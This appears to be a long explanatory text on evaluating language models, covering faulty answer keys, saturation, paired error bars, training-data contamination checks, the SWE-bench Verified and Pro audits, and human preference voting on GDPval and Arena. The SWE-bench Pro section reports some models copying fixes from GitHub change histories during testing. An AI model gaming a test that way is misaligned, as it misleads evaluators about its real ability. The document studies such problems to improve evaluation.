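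Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions released in 2025, was meant to be harder than MMLU. Its makers accepted a question only if leading models had failed it. This rule makes the test hard, but it also favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions with a literature-search agent and human experts. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025) reports that published research contradicted 29% of the answers, plus or minus 3.7 points. For a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, the answer key lists oganesson, which is probably not a gas. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, each lasting less than a second.

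The exam's makers then ran their own review and estimated the error rate in this area at about 18%. The true rate is uncertain, but either figure is large compared with the gaps between leading models. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed the whole exam and corrected many of the questions and answers. On the revised version, seven leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher.

*ARC Prize 2025* describes a better safeguard against wrong answer keys for puzzles that need no special knowledge. Each task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public working independently. Programming benchmarks have a similar problem when a test rejects a working program, which OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified.

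A small error rate in the answer key matters most for scores near the top of the scale. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the key is wrong on 25 of 500 questions (5%) and a model scores 94%, matching the key on 470. If it never gave the key's wrong answer, all 470 of those answers are correct, and it may also have been right on all 25 faulty questions, so its true accuracy could be as high as 99%. If it gave the key's wrong answer on all 25, because it shares a common misconception or was trained on the key, only 445 of its answers are correct and its true accuracy is 89%.

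A model that answered every question correctly would score 95%, because the key is wrong on the other 5%. A model that scores 94% may have answered anywhere from 89% to 99% of the questions correctly, even before allowing for sampling error. To score 96%, a model has to give the same wrong answer as the key on at least five questions, so any score above 95% partly reflects wrong answers.

The easiest way to audit a benchmark's answer key is to reread the questions on which several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. The reviewer shouldn't know which answer came from the models and which from the key. If resources allow, they should also check a random sample of the other questions, because the models and the key can give the same wrong answer.

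### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates models. For example, ARC Prize's *Results* page lists ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest benchmark in the series. The same ten range from 89.2% to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored only 35% on ARC-AGI-3, so models with identical scores on the old test can still differ greatly in ability.

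The ceiling may be lower than 100%. If the answer key is wrong on 5% of the questions, models that score 93% and 95% may both have learned everything the test can measure. Whether a benchmark is saturated can also depend on the setup. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said in September that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, which was true with the adapter harness. On the Standard harness, the best and worst of the three models in the table above are still more than 30 points apart.

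When a test saturates, an evaluator can replace it with a harder one or look at the few questions that models still miss. Restating the remaining differences to make them look larger does not work. Halving the error rate from 2% to 1% on a 500-question test means going from ten errors to five, and a handful of mistakes in the answer key could account for all of them.

### Error bars for a difference

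Suppose the setup is sound and the answer key has no errors. Models A and B answer the same 500 tenancy questions, and A scores 84% while B scores 82%. (The numbers in this example are invented.) We want to know whether A would also score higher on a new set of similar questions.

The simplest calculation treats the two scores as if they came from separate samples. The standard error of the difference is then

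√(SE_A² + SE_B²) = √(0.84 × 0.16/500 + 0.82 × 0.18/500) ≈ 0.024.

Multiplied by 1.96, this gives a 95% interval of 2 ± 4.7 points for A's lead.

This wastes information, because both models faced the same questions. Most questions are easy for both or hard for both, and these reveal nothing about which model is better. Suppose that both were right on 395 questions and both wrong on 65, while A alone was right on 25 and B alone on 15. The evaluator gives each question a difference of 1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right, and 0 otherwise. With *b* questions in A's favour, *c* in B's favour and *n* in total, the standard error of the average difference is

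√{[(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²]/*n*} = √[(0.08 − 0.0004)/500] ≈ 0.0126.

The lead is now 2 ± 2.5 points. Miller gives an equivalent formula, √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B), where *r* is the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions. Here *r* is about 0.72, but Miller found values between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular tests, so the gain from pairing is usually somewhat smaller than in this example. Pairing only requires keeping the result for each question.

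The paired interval runs from −0.5 to 4.5 points. It includes zero, so the test has not shown that A is better. The advice service wanted a lead of at least 5 points, and the whole interval is below that, so the result counts against the service's claim. The unpaired interval reaches 6.7, so it would not have excluded a lead of that size.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point lead, the evaluator would need about 1,560 questions if the models still disagreed on 8% of them, or about 5,500 without pairing. Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If the 500 questions came from 50 leases, with ten questions on each, a model could lose ten marks by misreading one lease, so the evaluator would have to calculate the standard error from differences between leases.

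All these intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages over many questions roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) show in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that such intervals are often too narrow for small question sets. A model that solves all 30 problems from one year's AIME gets a standard error of zero, as if it could never fail. One that solves 28 gets an interval from 84% to 102%. The Wilson interval, an older formula that works better on small samples, gives 89% to 100% for the first model and 79% to 98% for the second.

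The objection applies even with 500 questions, because only 40 of them separate A from B. An exact calculation is easy here. If the models were equally good, each of the 40 would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 25 to 15 would occur about 15% of the time.

### What static benchmarks are good for

Anyone with the saved questions and setup can run a static benchmark again, and people who disagree about an answer can check it against the lease. Marking usually costs almost nothing, but running the model can be expensive. ARC Prize spent between $17,000 and $50,000 on each of its GPT-6 Astra runs. A few hundred short questions are cheap enough to run every week.

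This makes static benchmarks well suited to regression testing, repeating the same test after every change to see whether anything has got worse. The advice service could run its 500 questions whenever the provider updates the model or a colleague edits the system prompt. Even a saturated test is useful for this, because a fall from 98% to 90% is a clear warning.

You can't tell from a lower score alone why it fell. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 50 programming problems. The share of replies that ran directly as code fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running, but many people took the drop as proof that the model had become worse at programming. The change was a real problem for a company that fed the replies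 straight into its own software, though someone who copied the code out of a chat window would hardly have noticed it.

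## Checking whether the benchmark leaked into training

The error bars in the previous section don't account for contamination. A benchmark is contaminated for a particular model if the questions, their answers or close equivalents were in that model's training data. The score may then be too high. Most contamination is probably accidental, because developers train on much of the public web, where people post benchmarks along with solutions and discussions.

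### What can leak

The earlier question about a tenancy that began on 1 October, to which the answer is 31 March, could be duplicated in the training data in three ways. An exact copy has the same words, perhaps with different formatting. A near copy changes a few words or translates the question. A semantic duplicate poses the same problem in a different form. In an invented example, gym members must give two months' notice, ending no earlier than the end of their sixth month, and the question is when someone who joined on 1 March can leave. A model that learns to solve that problem can also solve the tenancy question.

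The answer to a benchmark question can leak into training data without the question itself. For example, a forum post explaining that people tend to overlook the second half of the clause would help a model considerably. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists solution fragments, discussions and text generated by other models among the material that may remain after a developer removes exact copies.

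Evaluators can check for leaks in five ways:

| Check | Access needed | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Text-overlap search | The training data | Exact copies and some near copies |
| Embedding search | The training data and a lot of computing power | Near copies and semantic duplicates |
| Asking the model to complete an item | The model, preferably without a chat template | Wording that the model has memorised |
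| Probability-based tests | The probability the model gives each token | Text that the model finds unusually predictable |
| Comparison with new questions | The model, and people to write the questions | Any leak that helps more with the old questions than with the new ones |

### Searching the training data

A text-overlap search looks for runs of words or characters that a test item shares with a training document. OpenAI searched for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. Short runs can match by chance. For example, the phrase "Express your answer as a common fraction" appears 6,519 times in the fully public training data of the model OLMo 2. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, searched the same data for 25-word runs from the middle of problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Runs that long are very unlikely to match by chance, and they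 turned up for 77 of the 219 problems long enough to check.

Rephrased or translated questions can often get past the filters used in this kind of search, according to studies cited in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026).

Outsiders rarely have the training data, but they can check whether the test is on the web. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) describes such a check on 20 programming tasks, in which the auditors searched separately for each task's identifier and for a distinctive passage. They treated hits only as leads, because an answer that is online may still have been missing from a given model's training data.

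Embedding search can find duplicates that share no wording. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The evaluator computes embeddings for the test items and the training data and looks for the closest pairs. Two texts can be close just because they share a topic, so a person or another model has to check which pairs are duplicates.

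### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3

The most thorough search of this kind is by Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They call contamination by semantic duplicates "soft", and define these duplicates as training items that teach a model enough to solve the test item. They chose Olmo 3, OLMo 2's successor, because its training data is public too. They computed embeddings for a random 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from later stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. This took two days on eight high-end graphics processors.

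For each test problem, the team took up to 100 close matches from each of five training datasets and used Gemini 3 Flash to identify duplicates. On 190 pairs the team had labelled by hand, Flash wrongly marked at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates as duplicates but missed up to 30% of some types of duplicate. A stronger Gemini model then rechecked the pairs Flash had marked as duplicates.

Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, and 75.9% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site, did too. The CodeForces figure is probably too low because the team searched so little of the pretraining data. The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds. For example, one exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the team found one in the training data, but almost any large collection of Python code would contain such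 a function.

Standard filters caught few of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced several developers' published filters, and the best caught 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs. All the filters together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. The team also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. Olmo's developers had reported scores on ZebraLogic and have since fixed the error.

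The team tested whether training on duplicates raises scores on MuSR, a benchmark of stories that take several steps of reasoning to resolve. They used a program to write duplicates of half of its 250 items, then trained Olmo 3 on them with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy on the other half, which the model had not seen in any form, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Training on the non-duplicates with the closest embeddings barely changed the score.

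That was a heavy dose. In the Olmo data, about 4 training examples in 10,000 duplicated any given MBPP problem, so the team applied this rate to MuSR. They took 10,000 ordinary training examples and replaced 500 of them with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, they compared each model with a version trained only on ordinary examples:

| Model | Gain on items with duplicates in training | Gain on unseen MuSR items |
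|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

The rate is realistic for each item, but the duplicates together made up 5% of the training examples, which is a lot for one benchmark. The Olmo result, unlike the Qwen results, is also weaker than it looks. After five passes there was no difference on unseen items, and part of the final gap arose because the model without duplicates got worse.

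Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that duplicates mostly produce "shallow generalization", a gain that reaches other items in the same benchmark but not related benchmarks. The evidence that it doesn't reach related benchmarks is thin. They used TrueDetective, a set of detective stories, as the control for MuSR, and Olmo's score on it stayed flat. But Olmo scored only 28% there, against about 24% for random guessing, so the stories may have been too hard for an improvement to show. The control for ZebraLogic was a set of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. Only the MBPP experiment had a closely related control that the model could handle, another set of Python exercises called HumanEval. Training on MBPP duplicates raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on unseen MBPP items.

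How much this matters depends on what the score is used to show. If a model has learned to calculate notice dates from hundreds of similar problems, a tenants' advice service that needs those dates is no worse off, but the same score would be poor evidence that the model reasons well about unfamiliar contracts. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance.

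### Testing the model's memory

When the training data is secret, the most direct way to check for leakage is to give the model the first part of a test item and see whether it produces the rest. Anand cites an earlier study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 54.6% of them word for word. It completed almost none of the problems published after its training.

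Anand tested how often this method goes wrong, using seven open-weight models and 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026. The 2026 problems are newer than all the models. No model completed a problem exactly when given the first 60% of it, but the models did so 8.6% of the time when given 80%. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to complete. Counting a large overlap of words as a match produced false alarms even at 60%.

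The test is therefore most useful when the evaluator shows at most 60% of the item, leaves at least 15 words to complete and requires an exact match. Running unrelated models on the same items also helps, because if they complete an item too, its ending was probably predictable.

Even a careful test can miss contamination. Two of the models Anand tested were DeepSeek models built on the Qwen2.5-Math family, yet they reproduced almost no text beyond what unrelated models also reproduced. They may have lost the exact wording of the problems but still benefited from exposure to them, though Anand does not claim to have proved this. The test also works best without a chat template, so anyone testing a closed model usually has to get it to reproduce the wording in conversation.

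Probability-based tests rely on a model's tendency to give a higher probability to text it has trained on, so the model doesn't have to recite anything. The evaluator adds up the log probabilities of an item's tokens and divides by the item's length. Many providers don't reveal these probabilities, and a high value may just mean that the wording is conventional. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that most older methods fail because developers train models on enormous collections of text, usually only once, which leaves only a faint trace.

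Some newer methods combine weak evidence of leakage from across a whole benchmark. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) describes one that needs comparison items from the same source that the model has certainly not seen, which evaluators rarely have. Another measures how the model's confidence changes when the prompt includes other items from the same benchmark. It gives a percentage, and results between 60% and 80% are inconclusive without other models for comparison. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that detection methods become less reliable after reinforcement learning and in some cases do no better than chance. A negative result from any of these tests is weak evidence that the model was not trained on the benchmark.

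### GSM1k and the drop on new questions

An evaluator can measure the effect of a leak without finding the leak itself, by writing new questions that match the old ones and comparing scores on the two sets. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, GSM1k. The data company Scale AI paid people to write its 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems mentioned earlier. The models tested in the paper are now outdated, but the method is still worth copying.

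Most of the effort went into matching the difficulty of GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, and wrote a new one with that many steps, without help from a language model. Other workers solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the answers differed. Finally, the team dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

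The team then checked whether the new problems matched the old ones. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. The team also tested two models trained before GSM8K existed and found little difference between the sets, but this is weaker evidence because one of the models, GPT-2, solved under 1% of either set.

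The largest drop was 8.0 points, for Yi-6B-Chat, which scored 43.7% on GSM8K and 35.7% on GSM1k. A mathematics model based on Mistral 7B lost 7.2 points, and Microsoft's small Phi-2 lost 6.3. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models hardly dropped. GPT-4o scored 93.1% on GSM8K and 92.9% on GSM1k, and Claude 3 Opus scored 2.2 points higher on GSM1k.

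A pattern of drops across a model family is more convincing than any single drop, because sampling error and the choice of prompt also affect scores. For a model that scores around 75%, sampling error alone is about 3.4 points either way. When Zhang and colleagues changed the worked examples in the prompt, the gap for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while the gap for a preview version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5.

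The team also used the probability test to check whether memorisation explained the drops. Models that gave higher probabilities to the GSM8K problems tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The paper's abstract labels this number as a squared correlation, which would imply a much stronger link. There were clear exceptions. The Mistral-based mathematics model had a large drop but gave the problems fairly low probabilities. Its developers had trained it with a reward model built on synthetic data, which may have carried information about the solutions. The Llemma models gave the problems high probabilities and hardly dropped, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

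Phi-2 still solved about half of the new problems, so a drop doesn't mean that a model can only recite. A model that shows no drop can still have seen the test. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the strongest models had learned enough arithmetic to solve new problems regardless of what had leaked. This kind of comparison could also miss soft contamination. In the MuSR experiment, duplicates of some items raised scores on the others almost as much, so a leak of that kind would raise scores on both the old and the new set.

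### A comparison with 200 new questions

Suppose a model scores 90% on 1,000 public tenancy questions and 84% on 200 new ones (these numbers are invented). Each question belongs to only one set, so the evaluator can't pair the results and has to use the formula for separate samples:

√(0.90 × 0.10/1,000 + 0.84 × 0.16/200) ≈ 0.0276.

The gap is 6 ± 5.4 points, or from 0.6 to 11.4. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the new set being small. With 1,000 new questions and the same scores, the margin of error would be 2.9 points.

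The interval excludes zero, but that is weak evidence of a leak unless the two sets are equally hard. The model imagined earlier, which answers 95% of end-date questions and 70% of deposit questions correctly, would score 90% on the benchmark if 80% of its questions were about end dates. Even without a leak, it would score only 84% on the new questions if 56% of them were about end dates.

Besides matching the questions as Scale AI did, the evaluator can run several other models on both sets. If all of them lose about 6 points, the new questions are probably harder. If only one model does, contamination becomes a much better explanation.

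### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real software bugs. It uses problem reports and human-written fixes from 12 public Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and its solution counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers screen the tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, and published 500 of the tasks as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of programming ability. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it.

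One reason was that models could recall the benchmark from training. To test this, GPT-5 questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, in a check run by OpenAI. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could change its approach along the way. Because GPT-5 could see the correct fix, a judge model checked in the strongest cases that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

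All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix for a fault in the login code of Django, a web framework, after seeing a snippet of the task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed, and quoted a comment from the code verbatim. Gemini 3 Flash produced a complete fix and details of the task's description from the task's identifier alone. OpenAI published examples but no overall rate. The audit shows that all three models had seen at least some of the tasks, but not how many, or how much this raised their scores.

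Models can also benefit from text that was never part of the benchmark. In one Django task, the tests required an `edit_only` option that the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this option around version 4.1, which is the kind of information found in release notes.

The other reason was flawed tests. OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that the description didn't give. Others checked for features that the description didn't mention.

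*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that the 59.4% comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. People often misreport the 59.4% as the share of all 500 tasks that are broken. The rate among the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit is probably much lower, because unfair tests can themselves cause models to fail. Before the audit, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page put the error rate for the whole set at 5–10%. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

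The two problems make each other worse, since the easiest way to pass an unfair test is to remember the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the benchmark's top score had risen in the previous six months. A model that solved every task except the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the top score was 97.0% by September 2026. Good guesses about what the original programmers wrote may explain some of the difference, but recall is an obvious possible cause.

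### The trouble with its successor

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, while comparable models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) points out that the new tasks were also longer and harder, so the gap may not be due to contamination alone.

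The day after the recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Many tests barely checked the required function, and one accepted only a wrong answer. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. This time the percentage refers to the whole public set. OpenAI's automated review, with a researcher making the final decisions, found 200 broken tasks, and its engineers found 249.

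Some models also copied answers during the test. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models had taken solutions from the projects' change histories, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found that one leading model had copied fixes from GitHub, which hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The 114 it no longer solved make up almost 16% of the benchmark.

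Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, after 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the review. In 223 of those cases, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, so not all 480 were necessarily unfair. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in the repaired set, so many of the earlier failures were evidently caused by flaws in the benchmark. The new protocol stops models from looking up fixes during the test, but the fixes are older than the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out memorisation.

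### Private sets, dated questions and canary strings

The surest way to keep a test out of training data is not to publish it. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) releases 24 of its 100 programming tasks so that others can see what they are like, and withholds the other 76. Private questions are expensive. Scale AI paid its workers about $180,000 for GSM1k. Outsiders also have to trust whoever owns the questions, because they can't check the answer key. The LessWrong audit was possible only because the tasks were public. Even private questions can leak, because an evaluator has to send them to the provider to test a closed model. Zhang and colleagues kept a few problems out of GSM1k in case the rest leaked this way.

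Another remedy is to use questions that are newer than the model. LiveCodeBench collects programming competition problems and records when each appeared, so an evaluator can count only those published after a model's training data ends. LiveBench draws on recent competitions, papers and news, and replaces about a sixth of its questions every month, according to *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026).

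Dated questions guard against leakage only as long as someone keeps adding new ones. The sixth version of LiveCodeBench ends in April 2025, and the last public set of its harder offshoot, LiveCodeBench Pro, covers July to September 2025, so neither gives a clean test of a model trained on data from 2026. *Beyond Passing Tests* names SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live as programming benchmarks that still add tasks.

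New questions can also be harder than old ones, so the two sets again need to be matched for difficulty. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compares LiveCodeBench scores on problems from before and after each model's training cutoff. Later competitions are harder, so scores would fall even if nothing had leaked. The study corrects for this with control models whose cutoffs lie outside the period. If their scores also drop at the tested model's cutoff, their own cutoffs can't be the cause.

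Every new set of problems also requires retesting all the models. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) commits its maintainers to writing at least 40 new private problems every six months and rerunning every model on them. *GardenBench* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of benchmarking leading models grows by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

A canary string is a unique run of random characters that a benchmark's creators put in every file so that developers can find those files in their training data and delete them. It takes almost no effort to add, but it helps only if developers look for it. Someone who copies a question into a forum post will usually omit the string, and a semantic duplicate won't contain it either. OpenAI also recommends protecting published files with a password, which blocks automated collection but doesn't stop a person from posting the contents.

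In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that each leaderboard publish its audit results, its leakage checks and a second score on any cleaner subset. This could make the remaining risk easier to judge.

The tenants' advice service can guard against leaks more easily than a public leaderboard can, because it can write questions from its own enquiries, with personal details removed, and has no reason to put them online. It should check whether its agreement with each provider allows the provider to train on what it sends. It should also keep perhaps 100 questions out of routine tests. If a new model's score on the regular questions jumps, the service can test both the old and new models on the reserved questions to see whether the improvement holds.

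## Collecting human comparisons and turning votes into ratings

The tenants' advice service also wants to know whether tenants prefer A's answer to B's when they read both answers to their own enquiry. An answer key can't measure this preference, so the service has to collect votes. Leaks matter less here, because tenants bring new questions and there is no key to memorise. The result depends on who votes, what they see and how the service turns their votes into ratings.

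Evaluators usually ask people to pick the better of two answers rather than score each one out of ten. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chatbot Arena: An Open Platform for Evaluating LLMs by Human Preference* that it is hard to get a large crowd to use one grading scale. People's standards can also change over time, which is the conclusion in the title of *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of Arena votes. In a comparison, the same reader judges both answers on the same day, so a strict reader doesn't put either model at a disadvantage. However, as with any win rate, the winning answer may still be wrong.

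### Designing the comparison

The evaluator can write the prompts or let the raters bring their own. With a fixed set, every pair of models gets the same questions in a mix the evaluator controls. Raters who ask their own questions know better what they wanted from the answers, but their questions may not resemble the ones the model will get in use. The advice service can avoid this trade-off by asking tenants to judge answers to their real enquiries.

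Raters shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, and a program should randomly choose which answer goes on the left. Suppose people choose the left answer 55% of the time when two answers are equally good. If model A's answers always appeared on the left, it would get about 55% of the votes against an equally good model.

A tie option spares raters from guessing when they can't choose, but the evaluator has to decide in advance how to count ties. Suppose model A wins 45 of 100 votes, model B wins 30 and 25 are ties. If the evaluator drops the ties, A's win rate is 45/75, or 60%. If each tie counts as half a win for both models, the rate is 57.5%. Arena has used the half-win rule, according to Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*.

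Raters can compare single answers or whole conversations. Over several turns, a follow-up message sent to both models may make sense as a reply to only one of them. Raters can instead hold a separate conversation with each model and judge each conversation as a whole, which is more realistic but takes longer and adds noise.

Raters can make a single overall choice or judge accuracy, clarity and tone separately. The overall choice leaves them to decide how much each quality matters. Separate questions help explain why a model won, but they draw attention to things raters might otherwise have ignored, so it is safer to ask for the overall choice first. *DSArena* (2026), a voting platform for data analysis reports, collects voters' reasons along with their blind votes.

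Finally, raters need time to check facts if their votes are meant to reflect accuracy. A tenant who likes a fluent answer may need five minutes with the lease to find that the answer gives the wrong end date. The service could ask tenants to choose once before they learn the correct date and again afterward. If many of them switch, their original choices were poor evidence of accuracy.

### Visitors, panels and experts

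| | Open voting | Representative panel | Paid experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | Anyone who visits the site | People recruited to match a population | People who do the work in question |
| Typical prompts | The voters' own | The evaluator's or the panellists' own | Tasks from the experts' work |
| Time to check facts | Up to the voter | Set by the evaluator | Long, if the budget allows |
| What the votes can show | What the site's visitors prefer | What the population prefers | Which work is better by professional standards |
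| Main weakness | Nobody knows whom the voters represent | Panellists may have no stake in the answer | Few comparisons, at a high price |

Open voting is cheap and brings in a wide range of prompts, but the evaluator cannot control who votes. With a panel, the evaluator can record traits such as age or region and correct for imbalances in them. Suppose 20% of the service's tenants are over 60 but only 5% of panellists are. If younger people choose A 60% of the time and older people 40% (invented numbers), A's win rate is 59% in the raw votes. Weighting each age group by its share of tenants lowers it to 56%. The weighted figure depends heavily on a few older panellists, so it is less precise than an unweighted figure from the same number of votes.

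Panellists may also read answers less carefully than real users do, and weighting can't correct for this. Someone paid to imagine a dispute with a landlord has less at stake than a tenant who is in one. The Oxford medical study had the same limitation, since its participants were not ill.

### Expert comparisons in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an expert comparison involves. It describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience based the tasks on their own work, and a task takes an expert about seven hours on average. In one task, an audio technician has to draw a stage plan for a touring band, with every microphone and monitor labelled.

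For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, other experts from the same occupation compared the models' work with a professional's. They saw the request, the reference files and the unlabelled documents, then ranked the documents and wrote down their reasons. Each model attempted every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model is about a year's work for one person.

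Two experts agreed 71% of the time. Ouyang's labelers agreed about 73% of the time on much shorter answers, so expertise and an extra hour did not noticeably increase agreement, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. The experts may also have guessed which model they were reading, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name.

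Claude Opus 4.1 did best in 2025, when the experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. It was particularly strong on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was more accurate, a difference the overall percentage doesn't show. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported rates on the same measure of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

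These percentages combine wins and ties. A model with 45 wins, 40 ties and 15 losses would score 85%, and so would one with 85 wins and 15 losses. Epoch AI, which tracks the results, therefore uses wins alone as its default measure. GDPval also makes the work easier than it would be in an office, because the prompt contains all the necessary context.

Hong (2026) describes a stricter test in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, for which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the two newer models named in the title. A model can match one professional's document on a well-specified task and still fall short of that standard.

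Artificial Analysis has also tested newer models on the GDPval tasks. In November 2026, its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The ratings come from blind comparisons, but the benchmark's page doesn't identify the judges, so the ratings can't be assumed to reflect expert judgment.

### From a prompt to a vote on Arena

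A visitor to Arena types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models of its choosing side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing one answer, calling a tie or rejecting both, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. The site hides the models' names until the visitor votes.

Chiang and colleagues report that in early 2024 the platform filtered out conversations that named a model or its developer, since those votes were no longer blind. It also more often showed the pairs of models for which another vote would reduce the uncertainty most. In a simulation, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between pairs to a given precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. For the overall ratings, it needed only about 5% fewer votes.

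The team also tested a way to detect users who vote at random or paste in nonsense, by comparing their votes with earlier votes on the same pairs. At one setting, the method flagged 14 users, 13 of them correctly, but missed 12 of the 25 bad voters the team had identified by hand.

Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which criticises practices such as private testing by developers, put the total at over 3 million in April 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that the total had passed 10 million by June 2026. The 100 million dollars in the title is annualised revenue from selling detailed evaluations to companies, including the developers whose models Arena ranks.

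Collecting more votes makes the ratings more precise without making the voters more representative. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. In their data, 77% of conversations were in English, and the average conversation had 1.3 turns, so most votes compared answers to a single prompt.

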